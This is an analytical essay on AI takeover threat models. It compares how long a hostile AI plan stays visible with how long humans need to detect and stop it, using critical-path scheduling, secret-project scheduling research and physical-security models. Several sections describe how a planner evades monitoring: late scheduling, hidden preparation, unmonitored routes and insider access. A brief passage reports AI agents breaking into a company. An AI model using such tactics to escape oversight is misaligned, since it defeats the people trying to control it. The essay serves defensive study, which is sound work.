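# How long an AI takeover plan would be visible, compared with how long humans take to detect and stop it

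## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A two-year plan that is visible for only a week can be harder to stop than a two-month plan that is visible throughout. Defenders need time to notice a plan and then time to stop it, and they can do both only while the plan is visible. The plan fails if it is visible for longer than they need and succeeds otherwise, however long it took to prepare.

The claim bears on arguments about AI takeover, in which one or more AI systems gain so much power that people can no longer stop or correct them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, describes the risk in two parts: an AI might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals people do not share, and it might also be able to overpower humanity. Nobody has ever seen a takeover, so people argue about it through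 scenarios, each with its own schedule. The total length of a plan and the length of its visible part need not change together, so people will not necessarily notice a long plan in time, and a short one is not necessarily hopeless to stop.

### How to find a critical path

A plan is a set of steps, some of which cannot start until others have finished. Builders cannot put up walls before they have poured the foundation, but the electrician can order cable while the concrete dries. A plan can be drawn as a network, with a box for each step and an arrow from each step to every step that has to wait for it. Project managers have used these networks to schedule work since the late 1950s, when Morgan Walker of the chemical company DuPont and James Kelley of the computer maker Remington Rand developed the critical path method.

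The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and it sets the shortest time in which the plan can finish. To find it, list the steps, write down how long each one takes, and note which steps wait for which. Then work forward from the start. A step that waits for nothing can begin on day 0. Any other step can begin once the last of the steps before it is done, so:

earliest finish of a step = latest finish among the steps it waits for + its own length

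The latest finish time this produces anywhere in the network is the finish date of the whole plan. The critical path is found by working backwards from the step that finishes then, choosing at each point the preceding step that finished last. Any delay to a step on this path delays the whole plan, while the other steps have slack, which means they can run late by some amount without holding anything up.

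The amount of work in a plan is therefore a poor guide to how long the plan takes. Ten teams working in parallel for a day do ten team-days of work in one calendar day. Defenders' detection and response also take calendar time, so the visible part of a plan has to be measured along its critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical plan, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, an AI system spends 364 days preparing where nobody can see it. Thinking steps take 280 of those days, and would take less time if the planner thought faster. Physical steps, such as waiting for a delivery or for concrete to set, take the other 84 days however fast the planner thinks. For now the planner thinks at human speed.

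Then the visible stage begins. It has a main chain of three steps, and a side chain of physical work that runs next to it. Both have to be complete before the plan succeeds. Counting days from the start of the visible stage:

| Step | Kind | Length | Waits for | Earliest start | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | thinking | 3 days | nothing | day 0 | day 3 |
| B | physical | 12 days | A | day 3 | day 15 |
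| C | thinking | 5 days | B | day 15 | day 20 |
| Side chain | physical | 9 days | nothing | day 0 | day 9 |

The main chain finishes on day 20 and the side chain on day 9, so the stage takes 20 days, though it contains 29 days of work. The side chain has 11 days of slack, so a defender who delayed it by a week would not delay the stage. Delaying step B by one day would delay the stage by one day. The critical path can change when the lengths of the steps change. If the planner found a way to skip step B, the main chain would take only 8 days, but the stage would take 9 because the side chain would then be the longer one.

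The 20 days are the plan's visible duration, V, which is the time along the critical path from the first step defenders could observe to the point of no return, after which no available response would prevent the outcome. In the example, the point of no return comes at the very end of the plan, which keeps the arithmetic simple, but it could come much earlier.

Two numbers describe the defenders. Their detection time, D, runs from the first visible step until one of them recognises that something must be stopped, and here it is 5 days. Their response time, R, runs from that recognition until a countermeasure takes effect, and here it is 10 days. They stop the plan if

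V > D + R

which in this case means 20 > 5 + 10. Put another way, on day 5 the defenders know what they are facing, the plan has 15 days left to run (its exposed time), and they need 10 of them. The countermeasure lands on day 15, with five days to spare.

The plan's total length, 384 days, isn't used in that calculation. The countermeasure would still arrive on day 15 of the visible stage whether the hidden stage lasted ten years or a month. Against the same defenders, the two-year plan in the opening claim would succeed, because its V is 7 days and the countermeasure would arrive eight days too late. The two-month plan has a V of about 60 days, so the defenders would stop it with about 45 days left.

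In practice, detection and response times vary from case to case, so the answer is usually a probability that humans stop the plan rather than a yes or no.

### Where the parts of the claim come from

The claim does not seem to have a single author, but two of its parts are easy to trace. *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), divides an imagined AI takeover into four phases. First, researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself. Second, the AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are, and its abilities increase rapidly. Third, in the covert preparation phase, it works out a plan and may hide its abilities and aims. Fourth, in the overt implementation phase, it carries out the plan openly.

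This resembles the invented example, with its hidden and visible stages, but the border between them is in a different place. The overt phase starts, in Bostrom's words, "when the AI has gained sufficient strength to obviate the need for secrecy". The point of no return has passed before anybody sees anything, so V is zero and no defender is quick enough. The same condition appears in his account of the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is so strong that it no longer matters whether people find out.

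The scenario also shows why V has to end at the point of no return and not at the end of the plan. Bostrom imagines that the overt phase might include construction across the whole surface of the Earth, perhaps over days or weeks. That construction would be extremely visible, but by then it would be too late for a defender to stop the plan.

If every takeover looked like this, comparing V with D + R would be pointless. The nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) comes close to saying so. Its *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would give nobody cause for concern until it was confident of winning. The piece also rejects as false the assumption that governments would have time to respond effectively after deployment.

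That conclusion depends on the planner being very capable. The AI has to do everything necessary out of sight and judge correctly when it has become strong enough. Bostrom assumes a system that is "strongly superintelligent" before the covert phase begins, and both assumptions may be reasonable for such a system. They are much less safe for a weaker one, which might misjudge its own strength or need some step that it cannot hide. *Superintelligence 8* (2014), a post from an online reading group on the book, also quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. Davis wrote that a supercomputer might stand to a human as a human does to a mouse, but that it might instead be more like an elephant to a mouse. An AI with a big advantage in thinking and a modest one in power might have to come into view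 while people could still beat it. The comparison is informative only in cases like these, where V is greater than zero.

The other part of the claim, measuring time by what people could do with it, comes from the book's discussion of takeoff. A takeoff begins when a machine matches an ordinary human adult in general ability and ends when it is vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. Bostrom sorts takeoffs into three classes. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, long enough to try successive policies, train new experts and negotiate treaties. A moderate one lasts months or years, which gives people some chance to respond but no time to build new safeguards, so they must rely on existing ones. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, and the outcome depends on preparations people made beforehand. At the slower end, there might be time for one simple, preplanned action, which he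 compares to opening the "nuclear suitcase".

Each class in effect sets a limit on R, but takeoff speed is not the same as V. Takeoff speed measures how quickly a machine's abilities grow, while V measures how long one particular plan is visible while people can still stop it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, define takeoff speed in much the same way, as the time between AI that is near human level and AI that far exceeds people in almost every area. Because neither definition involves a plan, an AI that took thirty years to surpass people could still have a visible stage of only one week, and one that surpassed them in an afternoon might then need a year of conspicuous building work.

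*A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, an essay published by the Institute of Art and Ideas, describes the largest gap between the AI's timescale and the human one. It argues that most writing about AI risk dwells on sudden catastrophes and overlooks how much a machine that does not age could gain from patience. Such a system could favour restraint and secrecy over spans much longer than any human plans for. No one knows whether a real system would be so patient, but if one were, knowing that its plan would take forty years would be no comfort.

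Bostrom discusses visibility mostly as a consequence of takeoff speed. In a slow takeoff, news has plenty of time to get out. A small group of insiders might keep a moderate takeoff secret, and a fast one ends before word can spread. The claim about visible duration instead treats visibility as separate from speed.

This changes what is at stake in the long debate over takeoff speed. Bostrom thought that a takeoff, if it came, would probably be explosive, and many readers disagreed. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of his book, collected several of their objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that innovation is too widely spread for a single project to improve vastly faster than the rest of the world. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought that growing complexity might one day stall AI research. In *Superintelligence 6*, another post from the reading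 group, Katja Grace (2014) laid out the case for a fast takeoff in ten steps and did not think it held up.

If the doubters are right and takeoff is slow, people will have years to build better monitoring and rehearse their responses, which may well reduce D and R. But a slow takeoff doesn't make V any longer. Someone who feels safe because AI will improve gradually still has to explain why the visible part of a plan would also be gradual.

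Grace also reports an objection from the writer Kevin Kelly, who argued that faster thought would not speed up technological progress in general very much, because slower processes would soon hold it up. The same reasoning applies to a single plan, and is the reason for separating thinking steps from physical steps. In the example, a faster planner can shorten steps A and C but not the 12 days of step B.

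### What has to be true for the comparison to work

The sum V > D + R is trivial. Whether it describes anything real depends on four premises.

1. The hidden part stays hidden. Suppose somebody discovers the invented plan on day 200 and sees it for what it is. The defenders then have the remaining 164 hidden days as well as the 20 visible ones, and they need only 10. A longer hidden stage also means more days on which a leak could happen, so total length can matter after all, by this indirect route.

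2. The visible part has a definite start and a definite end. Somebody has to be able to say which step was the first that defenders could have observed, and when it became too late to act. Neither date is likely to be obvious, even afterwards. The defenders in the example have a margin of five days, so a mistake of five days about either date could wipe it out.

3. Detection leads to response. Recognising that something must be stopped is not the same as stopping it. Bostrom gives a plausible account of how the two could come apart. In an imagined future, accidents with self-driving vehicles and military robots become rarer as the machines get smarter, and the public concludes that smarter means safer. When somebody finally raises a well-founded alarm, earlier alarmists have been wrong many times, large industries depend on the technology, and researchers have put too much into it to pull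 back.

4. The response works. The countermeasure that lands on day 15 has to halt the plan, and MIRI would say that against a superintelligence it wouldn't. Against a lesser opponent, much depends on what exists before the alarm goes off. Defenders who can reach for a tested measure may have an R of 10 days. Defenders who first have to invent one, and then agree on who has the authority to use it, could take far longer. Forethought expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress rapidly feeds on itself, to demand decisions on a timescale "far shorter than what human institutions are designed for".

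If the first premise is false, the defenders benefit, because a leak gives them time that the comparison left out. Being wrong about the third or fourth premise is more dangerous. If nobody acts on the warning, or nothing the defenders try has any effect, R has no upper limit, and even a plan that was visible for two years would succeed.

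## What counts as the visible part of a plan

A plan's visible duration starts with the first step that defenders could observe, but "could observe" has at least three meanings. A step leaves a *trace* if it has any effect that somebody could in principle find. It is on *record* if somebody has written down or stored the trace. It is *recognisable* if somebody could tell from the available records that a hostile plan exists.

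Suppose an AI system rents computers from a cloud provider. The machines use electricity, which is a trace, and the provider keeps a log of the account, the hours and the payments, which is a record. But thousands of other customers rent computers in the same week, and their records look much the same. Or suppose the system hires contractors to fit out a warehouse. The neighbours see the vans and the contractors file their invoices, but a mail-order business would have the same invoices for shelving and cable. Someone who had both the provider's log and the invoices, and knew that one customer was behind them, might become suspicious, but usually nobody has both.

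*Ambiguous Techniques*, a 2025 paper by Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, describes hacking techniques whose observable features are not enough to determine intent. (All three work at MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogues hacking techniques.) Defenders can tell some of these ambiguous techniques from ordinary computer use only after a forensic investigation, and several that look harmless one at a time can form a suspicious pattern when they involve the same machine or user. MITRE's tests of security products distinguish between recording an attacker's action and recognizing it as suspicious. According to *1H 2026 Examination of Cyber Hostility and Operations*, a blog post from Cynet, which sells such products, a product scores "none" if it presents no data about the action and "telemetry" if it presents data without indicating that anything malicious happened. Only a product that flags the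 action as malicious or abnormal gets credit for an analytic detection.

Banking shows how big the gap can be. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and any activity they find suspicious. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects these reports, received 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal 2025, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Of the cases that IRS criminal investigators opened that year, 88.6% had at least one filing associated with the main subject, but only 11.7% of investigations had started from a filing. Some of those filings may have arrived after the case began, and a large cash deposit doesn't prove a crime by itself. Still, investigators seem to have usually learned about the suspect from another source.

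Many of the records go unread. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted roughly 167 million cash reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4% of them in FinCEN's database (Reg Report, *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports*, 2024). An unread record is still recognisable if a competent reader would have spotted the plan in it, so the failure to read it is a delay in detection and belongs in D. Reading the record wouldn't have helped if a competent reader would have seen only a cash deposit.

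### One plan, three start dates

Suppose a plan reaches its point of no return on day 60. On day 0 a contractor clears out a warehouse for cash. The neighbours see it, but nobody records it. On day 20 the planner rents computers, and the provider logs the rental. On day 45 the contractors receive an order that, read alongside the rental log, makes sense only as part of a hostile plan. Somebody notices the connection on day 53.

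| V starts at the first | Start | V | D | Exposed time (V − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trace | day 0 | 60 days | 53 days | 7 days |
| record | day 20 | 40 days | 33 days | 7 days |
| recognisable step | day 45 | 15 days | 8 days | 7 days |

If the response takes 10 days, the defenders are three days late in every row. An earlier start adds the same number of days to V and D, so the exposed time stays the same. Taking V from one row and D from another gives the wrong answer. An analyst who counted 60 visible days from the first trace, but 8 days of detection from the first recognisable step, would expect to have 52 days left when there are really 7. Anyone who uses a published detection time therefore has to check which event it was counted from.

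The choice still matters, because the recognisable V is the most time defenders could get by paying better attention. Analysts who read and understood every record the moment it arrived would reduce D to zero and have 15 days, enough for the 10-day response. To get 20 days, they would need different records, because none that arrived before day 45 would have revealed the plan.

Collecting more records does not necessarily make plans easier to recognise. *Context to Confidence* (Cunningham and Feffer, 2026) looks for the smallest set of computer logs that would still let defenders catch ambiguous techniques. A log qualifies if it contains the information defenders need to tell malicious activity from benign, and if it is accurate, prompt and robust enough to justify its cost. Some logs capture the right behaviour too late or with too much noise to be useful. The cash reports may have a similar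 problem. The $10,000 threshold dates from 1972, and GAO calculated that adjusting it for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% a year since 2014. With the higher threshold, some plans would leave fewer records, but the number of recognisable plans might hardly change.

Computer scientists use "worst-case distinctiveness" to measure how long a plan can look like something else. Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, describe it as the largest number of steps an agent can take before revealing its goal. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) defines it for a pair of goals as the longest sequence of first steps that plans for both goals can share. In a simple example, an agent walks across a grid towards one of two exits. If the shortest routes to the exits split at the first move, the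 measure is zero. If they share a corridor of six squares, an observer can't tell for six moves which exit the agent is heading for. Kasumba and colleagues trained a model to predict the measure and used it to redesign the grid, for instance by blocking squares, so that the routes split sooner. Experiments with human participants confirmed that the redesigned settings made people's goals easier to infer.

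A cloud provider that asked its largest customers what the machines were for would be trying something similar. The question would give a hostile customer a reason to lie earlier, and the provider might be able to check the lie. But the measure counts steps, not days, so it has to be converted using the plan's critical path before it can be used to estimate V. Its assumptions also suit a walker on a grid better than a hostile planner. *WoRD* (2026), a paper on inferring goals from partial observations, assumes that the observer has a complete list of the possible goals and that the agent behaves as it would if nobody were watching. Neither assumption would hold for a planner that wants to stay hidden.

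### How to schedule a secret project

Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to planning and scheduling, have worked out how a planner would respond to being watched. *Managing a Secret Project* (Pinker, Szmerekovsky and Tilson, 2013) was the first study of the problem. Its project manager wants to finish on time while leaving an adversary as little time as possible to react, and can use deception, the timing of tasks, and "crashing", which means paying to shorten a task. *Timely exposure of a secret project* (Hermans, Hamers and colleagues, 2019) studies the same contest from the defender's side.

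For example, a coffee chain might want to open a branch opposite an independent café without the owner hearing about it beforehand. If the opening is a complete surprise, the café will lose 100 regular customers. Each week of warning lets the owner keep 10 of them. The chain needs at least 10 weeks to open, and the table shows the latest date it can start each step and still open in week 10. All the numbers are invented.

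| Step | Length | Waits for | Latest start | Exposed time if discovered | Chance of discovery | Customers lost if discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a lease | 2 weeks | nothing | week 0 | 10 weeks | 10% | 0 |
| Refit the shop | 6 weeks | lease | week 2 | 8 weeks | 20% | 20 |
| Hire and train staff | 3 weeks | nothing | week 5 | 5 weeks | 20% | 50 |
| Stock up and open | 2 weeks | refit and staff | week 8 | 2 weeks | 50% | 80 |

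In the 2013 model, each task has a detection weight, and the adversary discovers the project when the total weight of the tasks already started passes a threshold. Suppose the four steps have weights of 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the owner discovers the plan once the total exceeds 4. If the chain hires its staff in week 0, the total reaches 5 when the refit starts in week 2, and the owner has eight weeks left. If the chain waits until week 5 to hire, the total stays at 3 until then, and the owner has five weeks left.

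Finding the best schedule is not always this easy. Pinker, Szmerekovsky and Tilson (2014), in *On the complexity of project scheduling to minimize exposed time*, found that some versions of the problem are quick to solve and others are NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case. The difficulty depends on which tasks must wait for others, whether tasks compete for resources, and whether the manager can speed them up. This gives defenders little reassurance, because an NP-hard problem can still be quick to solve in some cases. Choosing which steps to watch is also NP-hard, and Hermans and colleagues solved it for a project of 124 tasks in an average of 0.006 seconds on a desktop processor.

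Their model replaces the threshold with chance. Each step i gives the project away with probability pᵢ, and it goes unnoticed with probability qᵢ = 1 − pᵢ. Even a step that nobody is monitoring can have some chance of discovery, through a whistleblower or an accident, which is close to what a leak rate measures for a hidden stage. Discovery happens at the start of a step, and the exposed time is whatever then remains of the project:

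τᵢ = sₙ + dₙ − sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the start of the step that revealed the project, and sₙ + dₙ is the finish date, the start of the final step plus its length. The exposed time has to end at the point of no return instead if that comes before the finish date.

The harm h(τ) stays the same or falls as the exposed time gets longer. To find the expected harm, take each step in order of starting date. Multiply the chance that every earlier step went unnoticed by the chance that this one is noticed, and then by the harm that follows from a discovery at that point. Add up the results, and finally add the chance that nobody notices anything multiplied by the full harm:

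H = Σᵢ (product of qⱼ over all steps j before i) × pᵢ × h(τᵢ) + (product of all the q's) × h(0)

For the coffee chain's late schedule, the expected loss is 0 + 3.6 + 7.2 + 23.0 + 28.8, or about 62.6 customers. If the chain hires in week 0 instead, the expected loss is 54.7. Waiting means the owner finds out later if hiring is what gives the chain away, but the chance that the owner never finds out is 28.8% in both cases.

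The 2019 paper proves that the planner's best schedule starts every step as late as possible. If we shift any other schedule so that it finishes on the same day as the late one, every step in the late schedule starts on the same date or later. Whichever step gives the project away, the defender then has no more time left before the project finishes than under the other schedule, and may have less. For any amount of warning, such as six weeks, the steps whose discovery would give the defender that much warning are either the same as in the other schedule or only some of them.

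The result doesn't depend on which steps the defender monitors or how well. To choose its schedule, a planner needs to know only its own project network and that early discovery is worse for it than late discovery. Keeping the monitoring secret therefore won't trick the planner into a worse schedule.

The theorem also covers the simple comparison of V with D + R, in which a response either arrives in time or doesn't. Suppose the café owner can block the opening but needs six weeks to do so. Under the late schedule, only the lease and the refit happen at least six weeks before the opening. The refit is therefore the critical detection point, the last one at which discovery still helps. The chance of discovery by then is 28%. It would have been 42% if the chain had hired in week 0.

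Starting late uses up all the slack. If hiring takes two weeks longer than expected, a chain that began in week 0 can still open on time. A chain that began in week 5 has to open in week 12, so an owner who noticed the hiring has seven weeks left instead of five and can block the opening. In the model, the planner knows how long everything takes. An AI system might predict the length of its own thinking steps well, but deliveries and contractors could take longer than it expected, and each delay would help the defenders.

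### Which steps should defenders watch?

If the café owner can monitor only one step, watching the lease prevents more losses than watching the stock deliveries, which are the last step. Monitoring raises the chance of noticing the lease from 10% to only 40%, compared with 50% to 95% for the deliveries, but noticing the lease gives ten weeks' warning instead of two. As a result, watching the lease reduces the expected loss from 62.6 customers to 41.8, while watching the deliveries reduces it only to 57.5.

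Watching both reduces the loss to 38.3. This saves 24.3 customers, less than the 26.1 from adding the two separate savings, because the second monitor adds nothing when the first has already exposed the project. Hermans and colleagues proved that these diminishing returns always appear in their model. They suggest that a defender who already monitors many tasks should spend extra money on responding better.

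They applied the model to a published description of a nuclear-weapons programme that has 124 tasks and takes at least 468 weeks, or nine years. Many of the early tasks look innocent because a civilian energy programme would include them too, and most of the suspicious ones come later. Monitoring raised the chance of discovering an innocent task from zero to 1%, and the chance of discovering the suspicious tasks that were easiest to monitor from 5% to 25%.

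With enough money to monitor ten tasks, and a chance of success for the programme that fell steadily with each week of warning, the best choice of tasks held that chance to 40.6%. Monitoring the ten earliest tasks from the easy group left it at 45.0%. Two of the best ten were innocent-looking tasks, chosen purely because they came early. The paper connects this to the criticism that monitoring under the nuclear test-ban treaty concentrates on explosions, which are easy to detect but happen when the programme is nearly finished.

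How early defenders need to discover a plan depends on how fast they can act on a warning. Hermans and colleagues also tried a case in which almost any delay was fatal. Even if defenders discovered the programme 50 weeks into its nine years, it still had a 63% chance of success. Six of the ten best tasks to monitor in that case were innocent ones, and the programme succeeded 91.3% of the time despite the monitoring. In the most forgiving case, discovery 50 weeks before the end cut the chance of success to 37%. Defenders could then wait for suspicious tasks, and the programme succeeded only 1.8% of the time. Doubling the number of monitored tasks to 20 never lowered the success rate by more than 2.4 percentage points.

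The researchers chose the detection chances and harm curves themselves, and say that their expertise in nuclear weapons is limited, so these percentages are not estimates for any real country. The pattern seems more reliable than the numbers. Random errors of up to 20% in the detection chances made the chosen set of tasks at most 4.5% worse than the best one, on average. Putting tasks in the wrong group had a much larger effect, raising expected harm to as much as 63% above the minimum when each task had a 10% chance of being misplaced. This matters for AI takeover because nobody has a tested list of which steps are suspicious.

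### Where an AI planner would break the model

The expected-harm formula multiplies the detection chances together, which is correct only if they are independent. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 20% chance of discovery. If the chances are independent, defenders will notice at least one step 89% of the time. If all ten instead depend on the same thing, such as whether one piece of monitoring software can recognise this sort of activity, defenders will notice either every step or none, and the chance of discovery falls to 20%. One AI system would be planning all the steps, and defenders might well be using one kind of monitor to watch them, so this lack of independence would probably favour the planner.

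Some kinds of dependence between steps would help the defenders. An alarm about one step can make people more alert to the next, an effect that Hermans and colleagues say their model omits. Steps can also share a resource. *The Project Scheduling Interdiction Problem with Delay Groups* (2026) studies how to delay an opponent's project when, for example, the same team of specialists must supervise several activities, so that occupying that team can delay more than one of them. An AI planner that ran every step from the same rented computers would have a similar weakness, because a defender who found those computers could then find the rest of the plan.

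The assumption that one detected step is enough to trigger action is harder to defend. Hermans and colleagues justify it with a study of terrorist plots in the United States between 1980 and 2004, in which authorities had registered an average of only 1.7 preparatory activities before an incident, so a defender who waits for a third sign may never get one. But their model has no false alarms, and when millions of suspicious-activity reports are filed each year, nobody will act on one odd rental. If the café owner needs two signs before believing in the plan, the chance of discovering it with six weeks to spare falls from 28% to 2%, because the owner would have to notice both the lease and the refit.

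People may wait to act even when they are sure what they are seeing. In a model of nuclear proliferation that the Rising Powers Initiative summarises, a state that sees a rival's programme watches it and attacks only when success seems imminent. People can also see a sign and misread it, as they did when OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. All of this favours the planner, but defenders could win back some of the lost time with responses that cause little disruption and are easy to undo. A company can suspend an AI agent for an hour on little evidence, but a government would probably need more to shut down a data centre.

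Finally, the 2019 model lets the planner choose when to do each step but not which steps to do. Real planners choose their route, and defenders often guess wrong about it. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) warns that analysts who expect other countries to make the same choices as the United States may overlook different activities. Iraq, for instance, chose an inefficient and uneconomical way to enrich uranium because the knowledge for it was available. New technology could create routes whose signs nobody yet knows, at a scale too small for existing monitoring to detect.

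An AI planner with more ideas than its opponents would have more such routes, and it could drop a step once it learned that defenders were monitoring that step. This is probably the most damaging failure for defenders, because it makes their list of what to watch unreliable. But an unfamiliar route is also untested, so the planner could make mistakes that expose the whole plan. Defenders would do best to look for steps that every route has to include. The coffee chain has to hire baristas however it gets its premises, but noticing the hiring gives the owner only five weeks' warning.

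## The timely-detection test: comparing the visible duration with detection and response

The café owner had to discover the new branch at least six weeks before it opened. Engineers who protect nuclear sites have the same problem on a scale of minutes, because an alarm is useless if the thief will be gone before the guards arrive. Bennett (1977), at the US weapons laboratory Sandia, published *EASI* (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption), a method for estimating the chance that guards will interrupt a particular attack in time. It was simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator.

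The test is based on the principle of timely detection. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a chapter from a training course, explains that defenders must detect an intruder early enough for the response to arrive before the theft or sabotage is complete. *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* (Rivera, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) describes security as a race that starts at detection. Obstacles don't count as delay until somebody has noticed the intruder, because until then no guards are on their way.

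### An eleven-minute burglary

Suppose a burglar wants to steal a painting from a museum, and the guards need 8 minutes to arrive after someone recognises the break-in. The numbers are invented, and any detection happens at the start of a step.

| Step | Length | Time left at the start | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the grounds | 1 minute | 11 minutes | 20% |
| Get through the door | 3 minutes | 10 minutes | 50% |
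| Walk to the gallery | 1 minute | 7 minutes | 90% |
| Open the display case | 4 minutes | 6 minutes | 90% |
| Leave with the painting | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 90% |

The critical detection point is the lowest row of the table where the time left exceeds the response time. In this example, it is the door, with 10 minutes left. If the museum first notices the burglar in the gallery, the guards will arrive a minute too late.

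The probability of interruption, P_I, is the chance of detection at or before the critical detection point. The burglar has a 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 chance of getting past the first two steps unnoticed, so P_I is 60%. The museum will notice the burglar at some point 99.96% of the time, but about 40% of the time it will notice too late.

The guards also have to win once they arrive. The probability of neutralisation, P_N, is the chance that they do, given that they arrived in time. The effectiveness of the whole system is the product of the two:

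P_E = P_I × P_N

If the guards succeed nine times out of ten, P_E is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%.

The museum could raise P_I to 96% by cutting the response time to six and a half minutes, which moves the critical detection point to the gallery. A display case that takes two minutes longer to open would have the same effect. A higher fence that keeps the burglar busy for an extra ten minutes, but is no more likely to reveal the break-in, would make the burglary almost twice as long and leave P_I at 60%, which illustrates the claim about total length.

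EASI itself allows for uncertainty about the times. Instead of a sharp cut-off, each step has its own chance of being early enough:

P_I = Σᵢ (product of 1 − Pⱼ over all steps j before i) × Pᵢ × P_C × Pr(time left at step i > response time)

Pᵢ is the chance of detection at step i, and P_C is the chance that the alarm reaches the guards. Suppose the gap between the time left and the response time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes, and P_C is 95%. A detection at the door now has only a 91% chance of being in time, but a detection in the gallery, which was always too late before, has a 25% chance. Overall P_I is 62%.

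Tsvetkov (2024), in *An Innovative Approach for Vulnerability Assessment*, ran a similar calculation 1,000 times for an imaginary research reactor. The intruder needed 315 seconds on average and the guards needed 174, but the guards were still too late in 1.2% of the runs. Both times were counted from the same moment, so even this failure rate assumes that the sensors detect the intruder immediately. The critical detection point was usually the last major barrier, but in the worst runs it was the first fence. Tsvetkov recommends using the critical path method to find the total time when several intruders work in parallel.

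Rivera and colleagues describe a bias that could also affect estimates of how long an AI takeover would be visible. To be cautious, security analysts assume that the intruder completes every step in close to the fastest time on record. The more steps there are, the less realistic the total becomes. If five independent steps each have a 10% chance of going that fast, the chance that all five do is 1 in 100,000. Splitting one task into six subtasks and choosing a fast time for each can also give a much shorter total than choosing one fast time for the whole task. A takeover scenario in which every step goes as well as possible has the same flaw, and its V will be too short.

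P_E may also be too high, because a planner may know the defences and may have help inside. In Ozkutuk and Chirayath's simulations of another imaginary site, in *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design*, P_I fell from 86% against an intruder with no strategy to 83% against one who knew the layout and the protection system. It fell to 73% when an insider disabled both detection and delay at some point along the path. An AI that a company has already given access to its computers would be more like the insider.

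Sandia rates a site by the path with the lowest P_E, since an adversary may choose that one. It also warns against multiplying P_I and P_N carelessly. The 2007 course found P_E along a path with a shortcut described in its own slides as "now-discredited". In real assessments, analysts turn the path into a detailed scenario and simulate it, so that P_I and P_N describe the same attack. This matters because guards who arrive with seconds to spare may be less likely to win than guards who had time to prepare.

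### The chance of stopping the invented plan

The plan from the first section has a V of 20 days and an R of 10 days, so its critical detection point is day 10, in the middle of step B. A defender who recognises the plan on day 11 is too late, because only nine visible days remain.

In the first section, detection always took exactly 5 days, and the defenders always won. Suppose instead that the detection time varies, with the same chance of detection at every moment while the plan is visible and still unnoticed. Detection times then follow an exponential distribution, and D now stands for their mean.

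To derive the chance of success, cut each day into n short intervals. With a mean of D days, the chance of detection in any one interval is about 1/(nD). There are nt intervals in t days, so the chance that nobody notices the plan in that time is

(1 − 1/(nD))^(nt)

which gets closer and closer to e^(−t/D) as the intervals get shorter. The defenders have until day V − R, so the chance that they stop the plan is

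P = 1 − e^(−(V − R)/D)

provided that V is greater than R. Otherwise it is zero. For the invented plan, P = 1 − e^(−10/5) = 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%.

| Visible duration | Detection always takes 5 days | Detection takes 5 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | plan succeeds | 0% chance of stopping it |
| 12 days | plan succeeds | 33% |
| 15 days | plan succeeds | 63% |
| 20 days | defenders stop it | 86% |
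| 30 days | defenders stop it | 98% |

The rule V > D + R underestimates defenders' chances against short plans, which they sometimes catch by luck, and overestimates their chances against longer ones.

The formula also helps defenders decide whether to speed up detection or response. For the 20-day plan, halving the detection time D raises the defenders' chance of success to 98%, and halving the response time R raises it to 95%. For shorter plans, halving R helps more than halving D. If V is only 11 days, the defenders start with an 18% chance, which rises to 33% if they halve D and 70% if they halve R. Better monitoring can't help much when a plan is visible for barely longer than the response takes.

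All of this assumes that the chance of detection stays constant over time, which is convenient but probably wrong. The chance may rise as signs accumulate and the plan becomes easier to recognise, or it may fall as people get used to something odd that has caused no harm so far.

Monitors might also be unable to recognise some plans at all. If this is true of one plan in five, and detection averages 5 days for the rest, the chance of stopping the 20-day plan falls from 86% to 69%. Records of past incidents would not reveal the problem, because their mean detection time includes only the plans that people caught. The same caveat applies to the measured detection times in the next section.

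The response time R can vary too. Suppose the response takes 5 days half the time and 15 days the other half. The average is still 10 days, but the chance of stopping the plan falls from 86% to 79%. If the response always takes 10 days but a countermeasure that arrives in time works only nine times out of ten, the chance falls from 86% to 78%.

### Does the length of the hidden stage matter?

The new formula doesn't count the 364 hidden days either. Rivera and colleagues make the same point about intruders, who can in theory take as long as they like over each step while undetected. In practice, a leak may expose them first, and how much that matters depends on the leak rate, the chance of discovery per unit of time.

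Suppose the plan has a 1% chance of leaking in each week of its hidden stage. The chance that it stays secret for 52 weeks is 0.99^52, or 59%, so the chance of discovery is 41%. Any discovery in this stage comes at least 20 days before the point of no return, which leaves enough time for a 10-day response. The plan survives both the hidden and visible stages with probability 0.59 × 0.14, or about 8%, so the defenders' chance of stopping it rises from 86% to 92%.

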